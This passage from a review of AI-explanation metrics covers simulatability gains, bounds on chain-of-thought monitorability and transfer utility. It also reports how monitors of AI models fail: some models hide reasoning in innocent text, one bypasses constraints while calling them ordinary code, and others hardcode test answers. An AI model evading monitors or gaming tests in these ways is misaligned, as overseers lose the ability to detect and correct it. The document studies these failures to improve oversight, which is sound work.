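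A high baseline score can't explain why people gained only a little, since they still got more than a third of the questions wrong. On presupposition flips, they did worse than chance even with the explanation.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why explanations helped in some cases and not others. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. When the changed question was nearly the same as the original, volunteers often predicted the same answer again and were right, so the explanation added little.

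Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed, which left volunteers unsure what GPT-4 would say. Some made predictions worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

The judges are a poor guide to what these volunteers would predict. On the questions that people also answered, the weaker judge made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge matched people an average of 56.6% of the time in both conditions. Two overseers guessing at random would agree about half the time. The weaker judge agreed with people most often on contextualised questions, at 82% with explanations, and least often on presupposition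 flips, at 30%.

### Does dividing by the remaining room settle it?

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible gain that an explanation delivers, and is meant to account for different baselines. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the weaker judge gained 30 of a possible 56 points (53%) and the stronger judge gained 16 of a possible 46 (35%). The weaker judge still gains more by this measure, though the relative gap is smaller than in raw points.

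The five simulators used by Mayne and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because all of them made a prediction every time. In the table, "errors removed" is each simulator's NSG, and the last column is the gain divided by the distance from the baseline to a hypothetical maximum of 89%.

| Simulator | Accuracy without → with explanation | Gain in points | Errors removed | Share of the distance to 89% |
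|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% | 50% |

Here the simulators with better baselines also predicted better with the explanation, so their smaller gains don't show that they used it poorly. Their normalised scores are still lower, but the difference nearly disappears with a maximum of 89%, and a slightly lower maximum would put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Qwen3-32B.

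Nobody knows the maximum accuracy an overseer could reach. Mayne and colleagues estimated limits from randomness in the explained models' answers, which imply a maximum of about 94% for Qwen 3 32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. The maximum with a given explanation could be lower, since the explanation may not mention the feature that matters in the new case. Errors that the explanation could never remove make up a larger share of a strong overseer's remaining errors, so dividing the gain by all remaining errors makes the explanation look less useful to that overseer.

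The weaker simulators were also more biased towards predicting a change of answer, so they had more room to improve. Explanations reduced the rate of wrongly predicted changes by 18.4 points for Qwen3-32B but only 5.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. A simple instruction might have achieved some of this improvement.

### When a strong overseer does worse

Dividing by the remaining room for improvement can't explain a gain below zero. *Would this change your answer?* reports such losses in tests on unexpected behaviour, where simulators had to predict whether an edit would change how a model responds. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

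The simulators ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and the explanations came from two Qwen models. Before the Qwen models were trained on explanations of such behaviour, their explanations helped none of the simulators. After the training, their explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes but were often wrong, and the strongest simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone.

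The strongest simulators lost accuracy by relying on explanations they would have done better without. Explanations also made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* suggests that this may be partly because of the model's limited ability.

### Naming the overseer and the baseline

A statement that an explanation adds 1 bit is incomplete unless it specifies the overseer and what that overseer had already seen. The chess explanation adds 1 bit for the club player and nothing for the others. The gain also depends on the model being explained. For example, the behaviour training by Pres and colleagues raised the simulator's accuracy without the stated rules from 73.0% to 78.5%.

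A small gain is much easier to interpret when researchers report the losses with and without the explanation, instead of only the difference. If both losses are high, as for the novice, a clearer explanation or some training might help. If both are close to zero, as for the grandmaster, the overseer doesn't need the explanation to predict the answer. If a test allows the overseer to decline, researchers also have to report how often it declined and how they scored those cases.

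## How much of a long reasoning trace can a weaker overseer use?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works out an answer. Traces can be thousands of tokens long. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports average lengths for two open models of 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. An overseer that has to check thousands of traces will often be a smaller, cheaper model than the one that wrote them.

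A trace also has a different purpose from most written explanations, because the model uses it to solve the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning shapes the trace only through its contribution to a well-rewarded final answer. A trace may therefore contain things that training has removed from the output, such as an intention to misbehave. But this training gives the model no reason to write clearly for a weaker reader. If a strong model can do three lines of algebra in one step, its trace may leave those lines out.

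People often misjudge which sentences of a trace influenced later ones, but most measures designed for traces concern *monitors*. These are automated systems, usually language models, that read a trace and flag suspicious or harmful behaviour.

### The most a trace can add

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how much a trace could help a monitor with unlimited computation. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the model's output and Y the property the monitor has to predict. Y might be whether a program passes its tests only because the model copied the expected answers into it. The monitor sees the prompt and the trace but not the output.

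Suppose one ideal monitor sees only the prompt and another also sees the trace. Both know the true probabilities and give the most likely verdict. The accuracy that the trace adds, δ, then satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information, in nats, that the trace contains about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If the trace contains 0.02 nats, the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

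The true limit is half the published bound. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the average amount by which the trace raises the probability of the chosen verdict, and Pinsker's inequality limits that amount to √(I/2), where I is the trace's information about the right verdict, in nats. For example, suppose half of all programs cheat, and the trace points to the right verdict 60% of the time. The trace then contains 0.02 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the largest gain possible with that much information.

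The bound is most useful when the trace contains little information. At 0.5 nats or more, it allows a gain of 100 points, so it rules nothing out. It is also very loose for rare misconduct. If one program in 100 cheats, a monitor that clears every program is right 99% of the time, so even a trace that reveals every cheat adds only 1 point, while the bound allows 33. For rare misconduct, the number of cases the monitor catches and the number of false alarms it raises are more informative than its accuracy.

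A trace can also reveal a lot about the output without revealing anything about the property. Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output. The first term on the right is the information it gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the output. For example, a trace may show which of two honest sorting methods a program will use but give no information about cheating.

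The argument that monitoring works best on hard tasks relies on the fact that if a model can't solve a task without a trace, the trace must contain information about the output. A trace can't help the monitor without that information, but having it doesn't guarantee that the trace reveals the property the monitor is checking for. A trace that explains an answer after the fact, or copies parts of it, also contains information about the output.

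### Misreading and misjudging

The quantity I(Y;Z|X) is the information the trace contains, and a real monitor may be unable to use all of it. Anwar and colleagues imagine the monitor working in two stages. It predicts the output from the trace, and then judges whether that output has the property. Let π be the true probabilities of each output given the prompt and trace, and q the monitor's estimate of them. Let g be the correct judgement of an output, and v the monitor's judgement. Then

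information gap = E[KL(π ‖ q)] and elicitation error = E[KL(g ‖ v)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The real monitor's accuracy is below the ideal monitor's by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

Suppose a trace contains the note "tests use 3 and 7, so return 9 and 49". A monitor that fails to predict that the program will just contain those two answers has an information gap. Another monitor may predict the program exactly but accept a list of ready-made answers as a solution, which is an elicitation error. If the information gap is 0.005 nats and the elicitation error is 0.015 nats, the total is 0.02 nats and the monitor loses at most 20 points.

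The two errors have different remedies. To reduce the information gap, one can choose a monitor that predicts the explained model better, or train it on examples of that model's traces and outputs. To reduce the elicitation error, one can use a more capable monitor, allow more computation for each judgement, or write better instructions.

A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, since it has the right probabilities for its own outputs. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text was its own best monitor. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have limited ability to hide reasoning this way. Their examples of this error are monitors that accept misleading justifications or follow instructions planted in the text they read.

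The information gap counts every mistake about the output, so it can be far larger than any loss of accuracy it causes. If a monitor's predictions are off by 0.05 nats per token over a program of 1,000 tokens, the gap is 50 nats and the formula allows a loss of 1,000 percentage points. Many of those mistakes could be about variable names. The formula is therefore better for diagnosing a monitor's errors than for estimating its accuracy.

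It also compares the monitor only with an ideal one. Better instructions might fix a large elicitation error, in which case the monitor failed to use information it could have used. But the monitor might also be too weak to judge the output correctly with any instructions, in which case it couldn't have used the information.

### Giving weak models part of a trace

A more direct approach is to test what weaker models can do with a strong model's text. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) built this into training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes the method as a game in which a weak verifier has to learn to reject the responses of a stronger, misaligned prover. Legibility here means how well weak verifiers can do this. The game uses finished responses instead of reasoning traces, and a different verifier, or a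 person, might not catch a prover that one verifier catches.

The later study, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, removes the adversary. Its measure, *transfer utility*, is how well weak models can finish a task after reading part of a strong model's trace:

1. Take a trace that led the strong model to the correct answer, and split it into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the problem and the beginning of the trace.
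3. Let the weak model continue the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and give an answer.
4. Repeat this with longer and longer beginnings, adding three sentences at a time.
5. Record whether each answer was right and what percentage of the trace the weak model had seen.

*First-order transfer utility* is the weak models' average accuracy after seeing each percentage of the trace, from 2% to 100% in steps of 2. With only five steps, for example, a trace would score 0.6 if a weak model were wrong after 20% and 40% of it but right after 60%, 80% and 100%. The test limits how much the weak model reads, as Wu's theory of limited reads does for the overseer, but the weak model can't choose which parts to read.

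*Second-order transfer utility* is meant to show whether the useful information is spread through the trace. For each trace, the team finds the percentage of the trace at which the weak model first answers correctly. They compute the entropy of these percentages across all of a strong model's traces and divide it by its highest possible value, log 50. If the first correct answer always comes at the same point, the score is 0. If it comes at 10% for half of the traces and at 50% for the other half, the score is log 2/log 50 = 0.18.

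This score should be low for a model that always states the answer in its first sentence, or always leaves the crucial step to the end. But each trace contributes only one percentage, so the score measures how much the position of the answer or crucial step varies between traces. If every trace revealed the answer in a single sentence, but at a different place each time, the score would still be close to 1.

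### Which models write traces that weaker ones can use?

The Carnegie Mellon team collected 84,396 traces, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 problems. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the LSAT (logic puzzles from the American law school admission test). The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. The team computed transfer utility only on problems that all 12 strong models had solved.

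First-order transfer utility correlated at −0.39 with the strong models' accuracy on the tasks, so more accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weak ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with an accuracy of only 58%.

There were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, at 70%, and ranked first for transfer utility. Magistral-Small had a middling accuracy of 62% and ranked last. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer utility works out to only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The team gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 for its figure of −0.39, but the interval must be that narrow because there were so many traces. It doesn't account for how the pattern might differ with 12 other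 models.

Length could also explain these results, because a longer trace gives the weak model more to work with. Length and first-order transfer utility had a correlation of 0.68. After the team removed the part of the score that length predicts, the new ranking of models still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, and the correlation with task accuracy went from −0.39 to −0.37.

Label leakage does not explain most of the differences between models either. Rankings based only on text that doesn't yet state the answer correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.92, with an average of 0.84.

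The rankings also depended little on which weak model read the traces. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had a correlation of 0.90, and a somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B, gave similar results. These readers are all small language models, and the team did not test whether people would find the same traces useful.

Like Chen and colleagues' precision score, transfer utility has no baseline, so we can't tell from a score of 0.6 how much the traces added. The missing baseline does not distort the ranking much, since all the strong models were tested with the same problems and readers.

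### Does transfer utility predict how well monitors verify answers?

To test whether the ability to continue a correct trace predicts the ability to notice a wrong one, the team asked weak monitors to judge whether traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, on problems that most of the strong models had failed. To make the others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer in the middle of a trace and edited the rest to match, keeping the length within 15% of the original.

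Transfer utility mainly predicted the monitors' *precision*, the share of flagged traces that were wrong. The table shows the correlations across strong models with Phi-3-Mini as the monitor.

| Problems | Type of error | Correlation with precision | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | Inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 |

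On MATH, monitors also caught a larger share of the wrong traces when the strong model had a higher transfer utility. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had a low transfer utility, the monitors' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.83 on inserted errors but only 0.47 on natural ones. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80. Natural errors are closer to what a real overseer would face, but they are harder to compare across models because the models failed on different problems.

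On the LSAT puzzles, higher transfer utility predicted fewer false alarms but had no clear relationship with the share of errors caught. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared once the team controlled for length, and for natural errors it was negative (−0.71). The team suggests that monitors can check a line of algebra from the trace alone but need outside knowledge to check a claim about chemistry.

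With about a dozen models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance, so the evidence for natural errors on MATH is weak after controlling for length. The team acknowledges that its results don't show that raising transfer utility would make monitors more accurate.

Ordinary training may do little to raise transfer utility. The team scored the traces with three reward models, which grade text for use in training. Among traces with correct answers, these scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility.

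A trace can have high transfer utility and still leave out something an overseer needs, because the weak model's target is the correct answer. For example, a trace may contain a full and correct solution but omit that the model that wrote it copied the answer from a file it was not supposed to open.

### Rating legibility and coverage

Having a language model read each trace once and grade it takes far fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses two scales from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person with the same language skills as the user can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the model's output.

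A trace can score high on one scale and low on the other. A clear account of something irrelevant would be legible but have no coverage. A complete proof encoded in unreadable characters would have a legibility of 0 but could still have a coverage of 4, because an expert who decoded it would find every step. Coverage is therefore closer to how much information a trace contains, while legibility is closer to how easily a person can extract it.

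Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and tested it on good traces they had deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs or an important reasoning step lowered coverage but often left the remaining text legible.

They then rated traces from difficult benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum.

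| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

By these ratings, nearly every trace was easy to follow and nearly complete. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 scored less than two points apart on coverage, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for transfer utility and GPT-OSS-120B ranked 11th.

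The two results don't necessarily conflict. The coverage scale concerns a person with the user's expertise, who may be able to fill gaps that stop a model with a few billion parameters. The studies also used different problems. But part of the difference could come from the rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is much stronger than the weak readers in the transfer test, so it might fill in a missing step without noticing that a weaker reader couldn't. One could test this by asking people with the user's expertise to reach the answer from traces with high coverage scores.

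Emmons and colleagues rate only traces that led to correct answers on hard tasks. They reason that on an easy task, the trace may be a justification the model didn't need to reach its answer, and that the trace of a failed attempt may be confusing because the model's reasoning was confused. This restriction makes scores easier to compare between models, but it leaves out failed attempts, which an overseer may most need to understand.

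The ratings do not measure whether a trace is faithful or whether a model could deliberately evade a monitor. A model could exploit the coverage scale by claiming in its trace that it guessed, because the scale gives full marks for this on multiple-choice questions. Emmons and colleagues recommend checking that such claims are rare.

### What developers disclose

Developers report some of these measures when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about it, such as whether a hint in the prompt had changed Astra's answer. The monitor saw the trace, the actions and final output, or everything. Its score depended on how many real cases it caught and how many innocent ones it cleared.

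For most trace lengths, monitors that saw only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer traces. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from information missing from the traces, which a better monitor could not recover.

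Some of the decline had other causes. In one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra described the same kind of workaround as normal modular code, which the monitor was more likely to accept. This looks like what Anwar and colleagues call an elicitation error, because the monitor could see what Astra was doing but misjudged it. In two other tests, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to the change.

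Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI also reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any trace. A monitor that depends on the trace has nothing to read in such cases.

Astra also has much more control over what its traces look like. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as good news. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its trace, such as avoiding a certain word, in only 0.3% of 10,000-character traces.

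Shorter traces are easier to control, so the later figures are not directly comparable with the earlier one. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. In Anwar and colleagues' analysis, that kind of hiding is what would make the information gap large.

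OpenAI expects the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that better base models and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace. They also report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

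Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes the company's automatic rater as a way to measure how legible models are by default, and says the company is similarly preparing for a time when traces can no longer be monitored. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found the model's traces legible and informative, but described monitoring as "more challenging compared to past models".

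Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote that report in an audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of disclosure: outside access to traces and details of the architecture, legibility, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour monitors catch, and how much the trace improves monitoring. All three companies fully reported the last and only partly reported the other four.

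The companies' figures can't easily be compared, because each company defines and tests these properties in its own way. Google DeepMind reports legibility on a scale like that of Emmons and colleagues. Anthropic publishes scores for legibility and faithfulness but uses different definitions. Davies and Bearman therefore propose a common 0-to-4 legibility scale, scored by a language model that is calibrated against human ratings. They also note that OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' traces in one incident report, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

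Most of these results come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders usually can't repeat without the raw traces. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to those traces. They acknowledge that companies have reasons to be cautious, since competitors could train models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final output leaves out.

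In one outside test, a monitor missed more violations when it had the reasoning trace. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it had only the record of actions and 51% when it also had the full trace.

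The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The arrangement that removes the information gap in theory carries this risk, since a model that predicts another's behaviour well may also accept its justifications. But Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or state how many records the comparison used. The miss rates also don't show whether the monitor became worse overall, because it may have raised fewer false alarms when it had the trace.

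## What is an explanation worth when the overseer must decide?

An overseer often reads an explanation to choose an action, such as approving a model's output or blocking it. Bits and prediction accuracy can then be poor measures of the explanation's value. Suppose an explanation correctly raises the overseer's estimate of the risk from 60% to 80%. The overseer's predictions improve, but its decision stays the same if it would have blocked the output at 60% anyway. Another explanation might be useless for 999 outputs but reveal that the next one would do serious damage.

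Decision theory values an explanation by the payoff it makes possible. Let s be the unknown state of the world, a the action, u(a,s) the payoff, and Z whatever the overseer reads. The best expected payoff after reading Z is

R(Z) = E[ max over a of E[u(a,s) | Z] ].

An overseer with nothing to read can do no better than take the same action every time, which gives R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a,s)]. The *value of information* is R(Z) − R(∅). Like V-information, it is never negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's advice the same way, and notes that people may gain less than this because they misinterpret the advice or give it the wrong weight.

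### Approving or blocking an output

Suppose a filter flags some of a model's outputs for an overseer to review, and half of the flagged outputs are harmful. The overseer loses 100 points for approving a harmful output, 10 for blocking a harmless one, and none for a correct decision. If it thinks an output is harmful with probability p, it expects to lose 100p points by approving and 10(1 − p) by blocking, so approving is better only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Without an explanation, p is 1/2 for every flagged output, so the overseer blocks them all and loses an average of 5 points per output.

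Explanation A sorts the outputs into two equal groups, with 20% of the outputs harmful in one group and 80% in the other. Explanation B identifies half of the harmless outputs with certainty. These make up a quarter of all outputs, and two thirds of the rest are harmful.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Information about harm | 0.28 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Accuracy of the best guess about harm | 80% | 75% |
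| Average loss per output | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Value of the explanation | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Value if both errors cost 10 points | 3 points | 2.5 points |

Explanation A predicts harm more accurately but is worth nothing, because even the outputs in its safer group are too risky to approve. Explanation B lets the overseer approve a quarter of the outputs. If both errors carry a 10-point penalty, the overseer should follow its best guess, and A becomes more valuable than B.

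An explanation can also be valuable even if it provides very little information. Suppose only one output in 1,000 is harmful, but approving it loses 5,000 points. Without an explanation, the overseer approves everything and again loses an average of 5 points per output. An explanation that always exposes the harmful output provides 0.011 bits per output and raises accuracy from 99.9% to 100%. It saves the full 5 points, twice as much as explanation B does.

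When nobody knows the exact costs, a researcher can compare two signals at every threshold for switching between the two actions. If one signal is at least as good at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every decision that depends on the same yes/no fact. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ran this test on five models that detect heart problems from chest X-rays. One model's predictions had the highest value at every threshold. Explanations A and B could not be ranked this way, because each is better for some costs.

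### Worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the value of information to explanations that a program computes from a case's features and the model's prediction. An ideal decision-maker already has the features and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the state. It could compute anything the explanation contains, so

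R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ),

where X is the features, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation. If X includes everything the model received as input, the prediction adds nothing either. This is the counterpart, in payoffs, of the data processing inequality.

For example, suppose the flagged outputs are computer programs, and explanation B comes from a tool that traces whether a program can send data elsewhere. An ideal overseer would work this out from the code, but an overseer with a minute per program can't, so it gains 2.5 points from the tool's report.

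Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that offering such an explanation "assumes irrationality". That is a harsh word for an overseer who lacks the time to trace 10,000 lines of code. They go on to describe three kinds of limited agent:

- A *misinformed* agent sees a blurred version of the features. An explanation helps if its relation to the state is easier to use than that of the features.
- A *misoptimising* agent has the right probabilities but sometimes picks the worse action, perhaps because it lacks time. An explanation may help it judge when to follow the model's prediction.
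- An *uninformed* agent has no idea how features or predictions relate to the state. It can benefit only if the explanation directly provides information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

These descriptions show how an explanation could help, but give no general measure of how much it helps a particular overseer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines *generalised V-information* as how much also seeing the explanation raises the highest expected utility that a rule in V can achieve. The researcher can choose any utility function. If the utility is the log probability assigned to the right answer, this is ordinary conditional V-information.

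### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure three quantities, the first two of which use the ideal decision-maker as a yardstick.

The *theoretic value*, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from the features compared with the best fixed action. It is the same for every explanation, so it tests whether the task is worth studying. Explanations can be compared by splitting this value into R(Z) − R(∅), the value of the explanation alone, and R(X) − R(Z), the value that remains in the features.

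The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(D), where D is the decisions people make without the explanation. R(D) is the payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve by seeing only those decisions. The explanation can supply R(D, Z) − R(D) of this value.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is its causal effect on the average payoff people actually receive. Researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning who sees the explanation.

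In the approve-or-block example, suppose the code is always enough to tell whether a program is harmful. The theoretic value is then 5 points, and explanation B alone provides 2.5 of them. B adds nothing to reviewers' decisions if they already approve exactly the programs that B identifies as harmless, but it adds 2.5 points if they approve only the other half of the harmless programs.

R(D) counts the information in people's decisions even when they misuse it. If a reviewer approved every harmful program and blocked every harmless one, an explanation would have no complementary value, because an ideal decision-maker could already get every case right by reversing the reviewer's decisions. But an explanation that corrected the reviewer's mistake would have a very large behavioural value.

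### Medical decisions, reviews and an audit

In their first demonstration, Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider the decision whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. They used hospital records, with blood tests for heart problems to determine who had the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the best fixed action's score.

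Showing similar past cases had more value on its own than LIME or SHAP, which score input features, but all the explanations fell far short of the theoretic value. They also added little to the human decisions, though a fixed rule derived those decisions from radiology reports and no doctor made them.

The next two demonstrations reanalyse other researchers' experiments, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive or whether product reviews were positive. The fourth uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people. The table gives the behavioural values as percentage-point changes in accuracy.

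| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | 10 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 8 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | 7 |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 |
| Audit of a model's training | One or two features | 0 |
| Audit of a model's training | Three features | 2 |
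| Audit of a model's training | Five features | 4 |

On hotel reviews, people deciding without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting important ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. So much of the gain may have come from something other than the explanations' content, such as closer attention.

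On product reviews, the explanations added almost no value beyond people's existing judgements, with one exception among the book reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their framework would have predicted that these explanations would fail. This is less certain than it sounds, because under their theory an explanation with no independent value can still help people use the features better, and a low value for R(D, Z) − R(D) doesn't rule out that kind of help.

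The benchmarks also depend on how the researchers simplify the data. Every review is unique, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to the raw texts could memorise the right answer to each one. To prevent this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar inputs and choose the grouping that performs best without a large drop on new data. They warn that people should see the simplified inputs too, or they might outperform the benchmark. The participants in the earlier experiments had read the original reviews, so R(X) is not a strict upper limit on their performance.

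For the audit, the researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. Qwen saw an input and one model's output, and had to judge whether that model was toxic. The explanations described in words the most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. With three features, an ideal decision-maker could get within 4% of the theoretic value from the explanation alone. Qwen gained only 2 points from three features and 4 from five.

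Guo, Ustun and Hullman infer that Qwen missed information it could have used, and suggest training as a remedy. But an ideal decision-maker's result doesn't show what Qwen could extract. The instructions may also have contributed to the shortfall, because Qwen was asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", while the correct answer depended on the model's training data. The benchmark may be too low if the features come from the audited model's activations. Such features can reveal which model it is even when the input and output do not, so the theorem about ideal decision-makers doesn't apply.

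### Helping people where they lack information

Guo, Wu and colleagues designed an explanation around what people miss when making judgements. In a preregistered experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had made two of the six features hard for people to use by hiding their names and changing their scales.

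One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. Noise in the first AI's inputs kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The researchers calculated that an ideal decision-maker who already had people's estimates could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points with the first AI and 2.0 with the second.

Some participants saw SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the features. Others saw both the scores and highlights on features that gave the AI valuable information missing from people's estimates. The researchers found these features using price estimates from a separate group. They highlighted a feature only if its information could raise a participant's bonus by at least 25 cents. The table shows how much people's percentage error fell between their first and second estimates, in percentage points.

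| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Uses four understandable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP scores by themselves made little difference. The highlights improved results by about 1 point with the first AI but seemed to reduce the benefit of the second. The differences for the first AI were statistically significant, but the tests treated each person's 12 estimates as independent, which tends to overstate certainty.

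Guo, Wu and colleagues also report that the AI with more complementary information helped people more, but the overall difference (6.24 versus 5.96 points) was not significant (p = 0.555). Without explanations, the AI with less complementary information helped slightly more. So extra information in the AI's prediction did not reliably lead to better estimates.

Their analysis of an earlier deepfake experiment shows a larger loss. More than 5,500 people judged whether videos were fake, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. People's first answers contained about 15% of the available decision value, the AI's predictions about 65%, and people's final answers only about 30%. People also made too little use of one clue, a flickering face, in their first answers, and seeing the AI's prediction improved this only slightly.

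A feature can have a large effect on a prediction and still be almost useless for the decision. In the first version of *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues examined predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. For one defendant, the number of prior offences raised the predicted probability by 0.186, more than any other feature, but added only 0.00004 to the prediction's value for someone who already had the human judgement. SHAP would draw attention to this feature, while an explanation based on decision value would not.

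### Training an algorithm on what people would see

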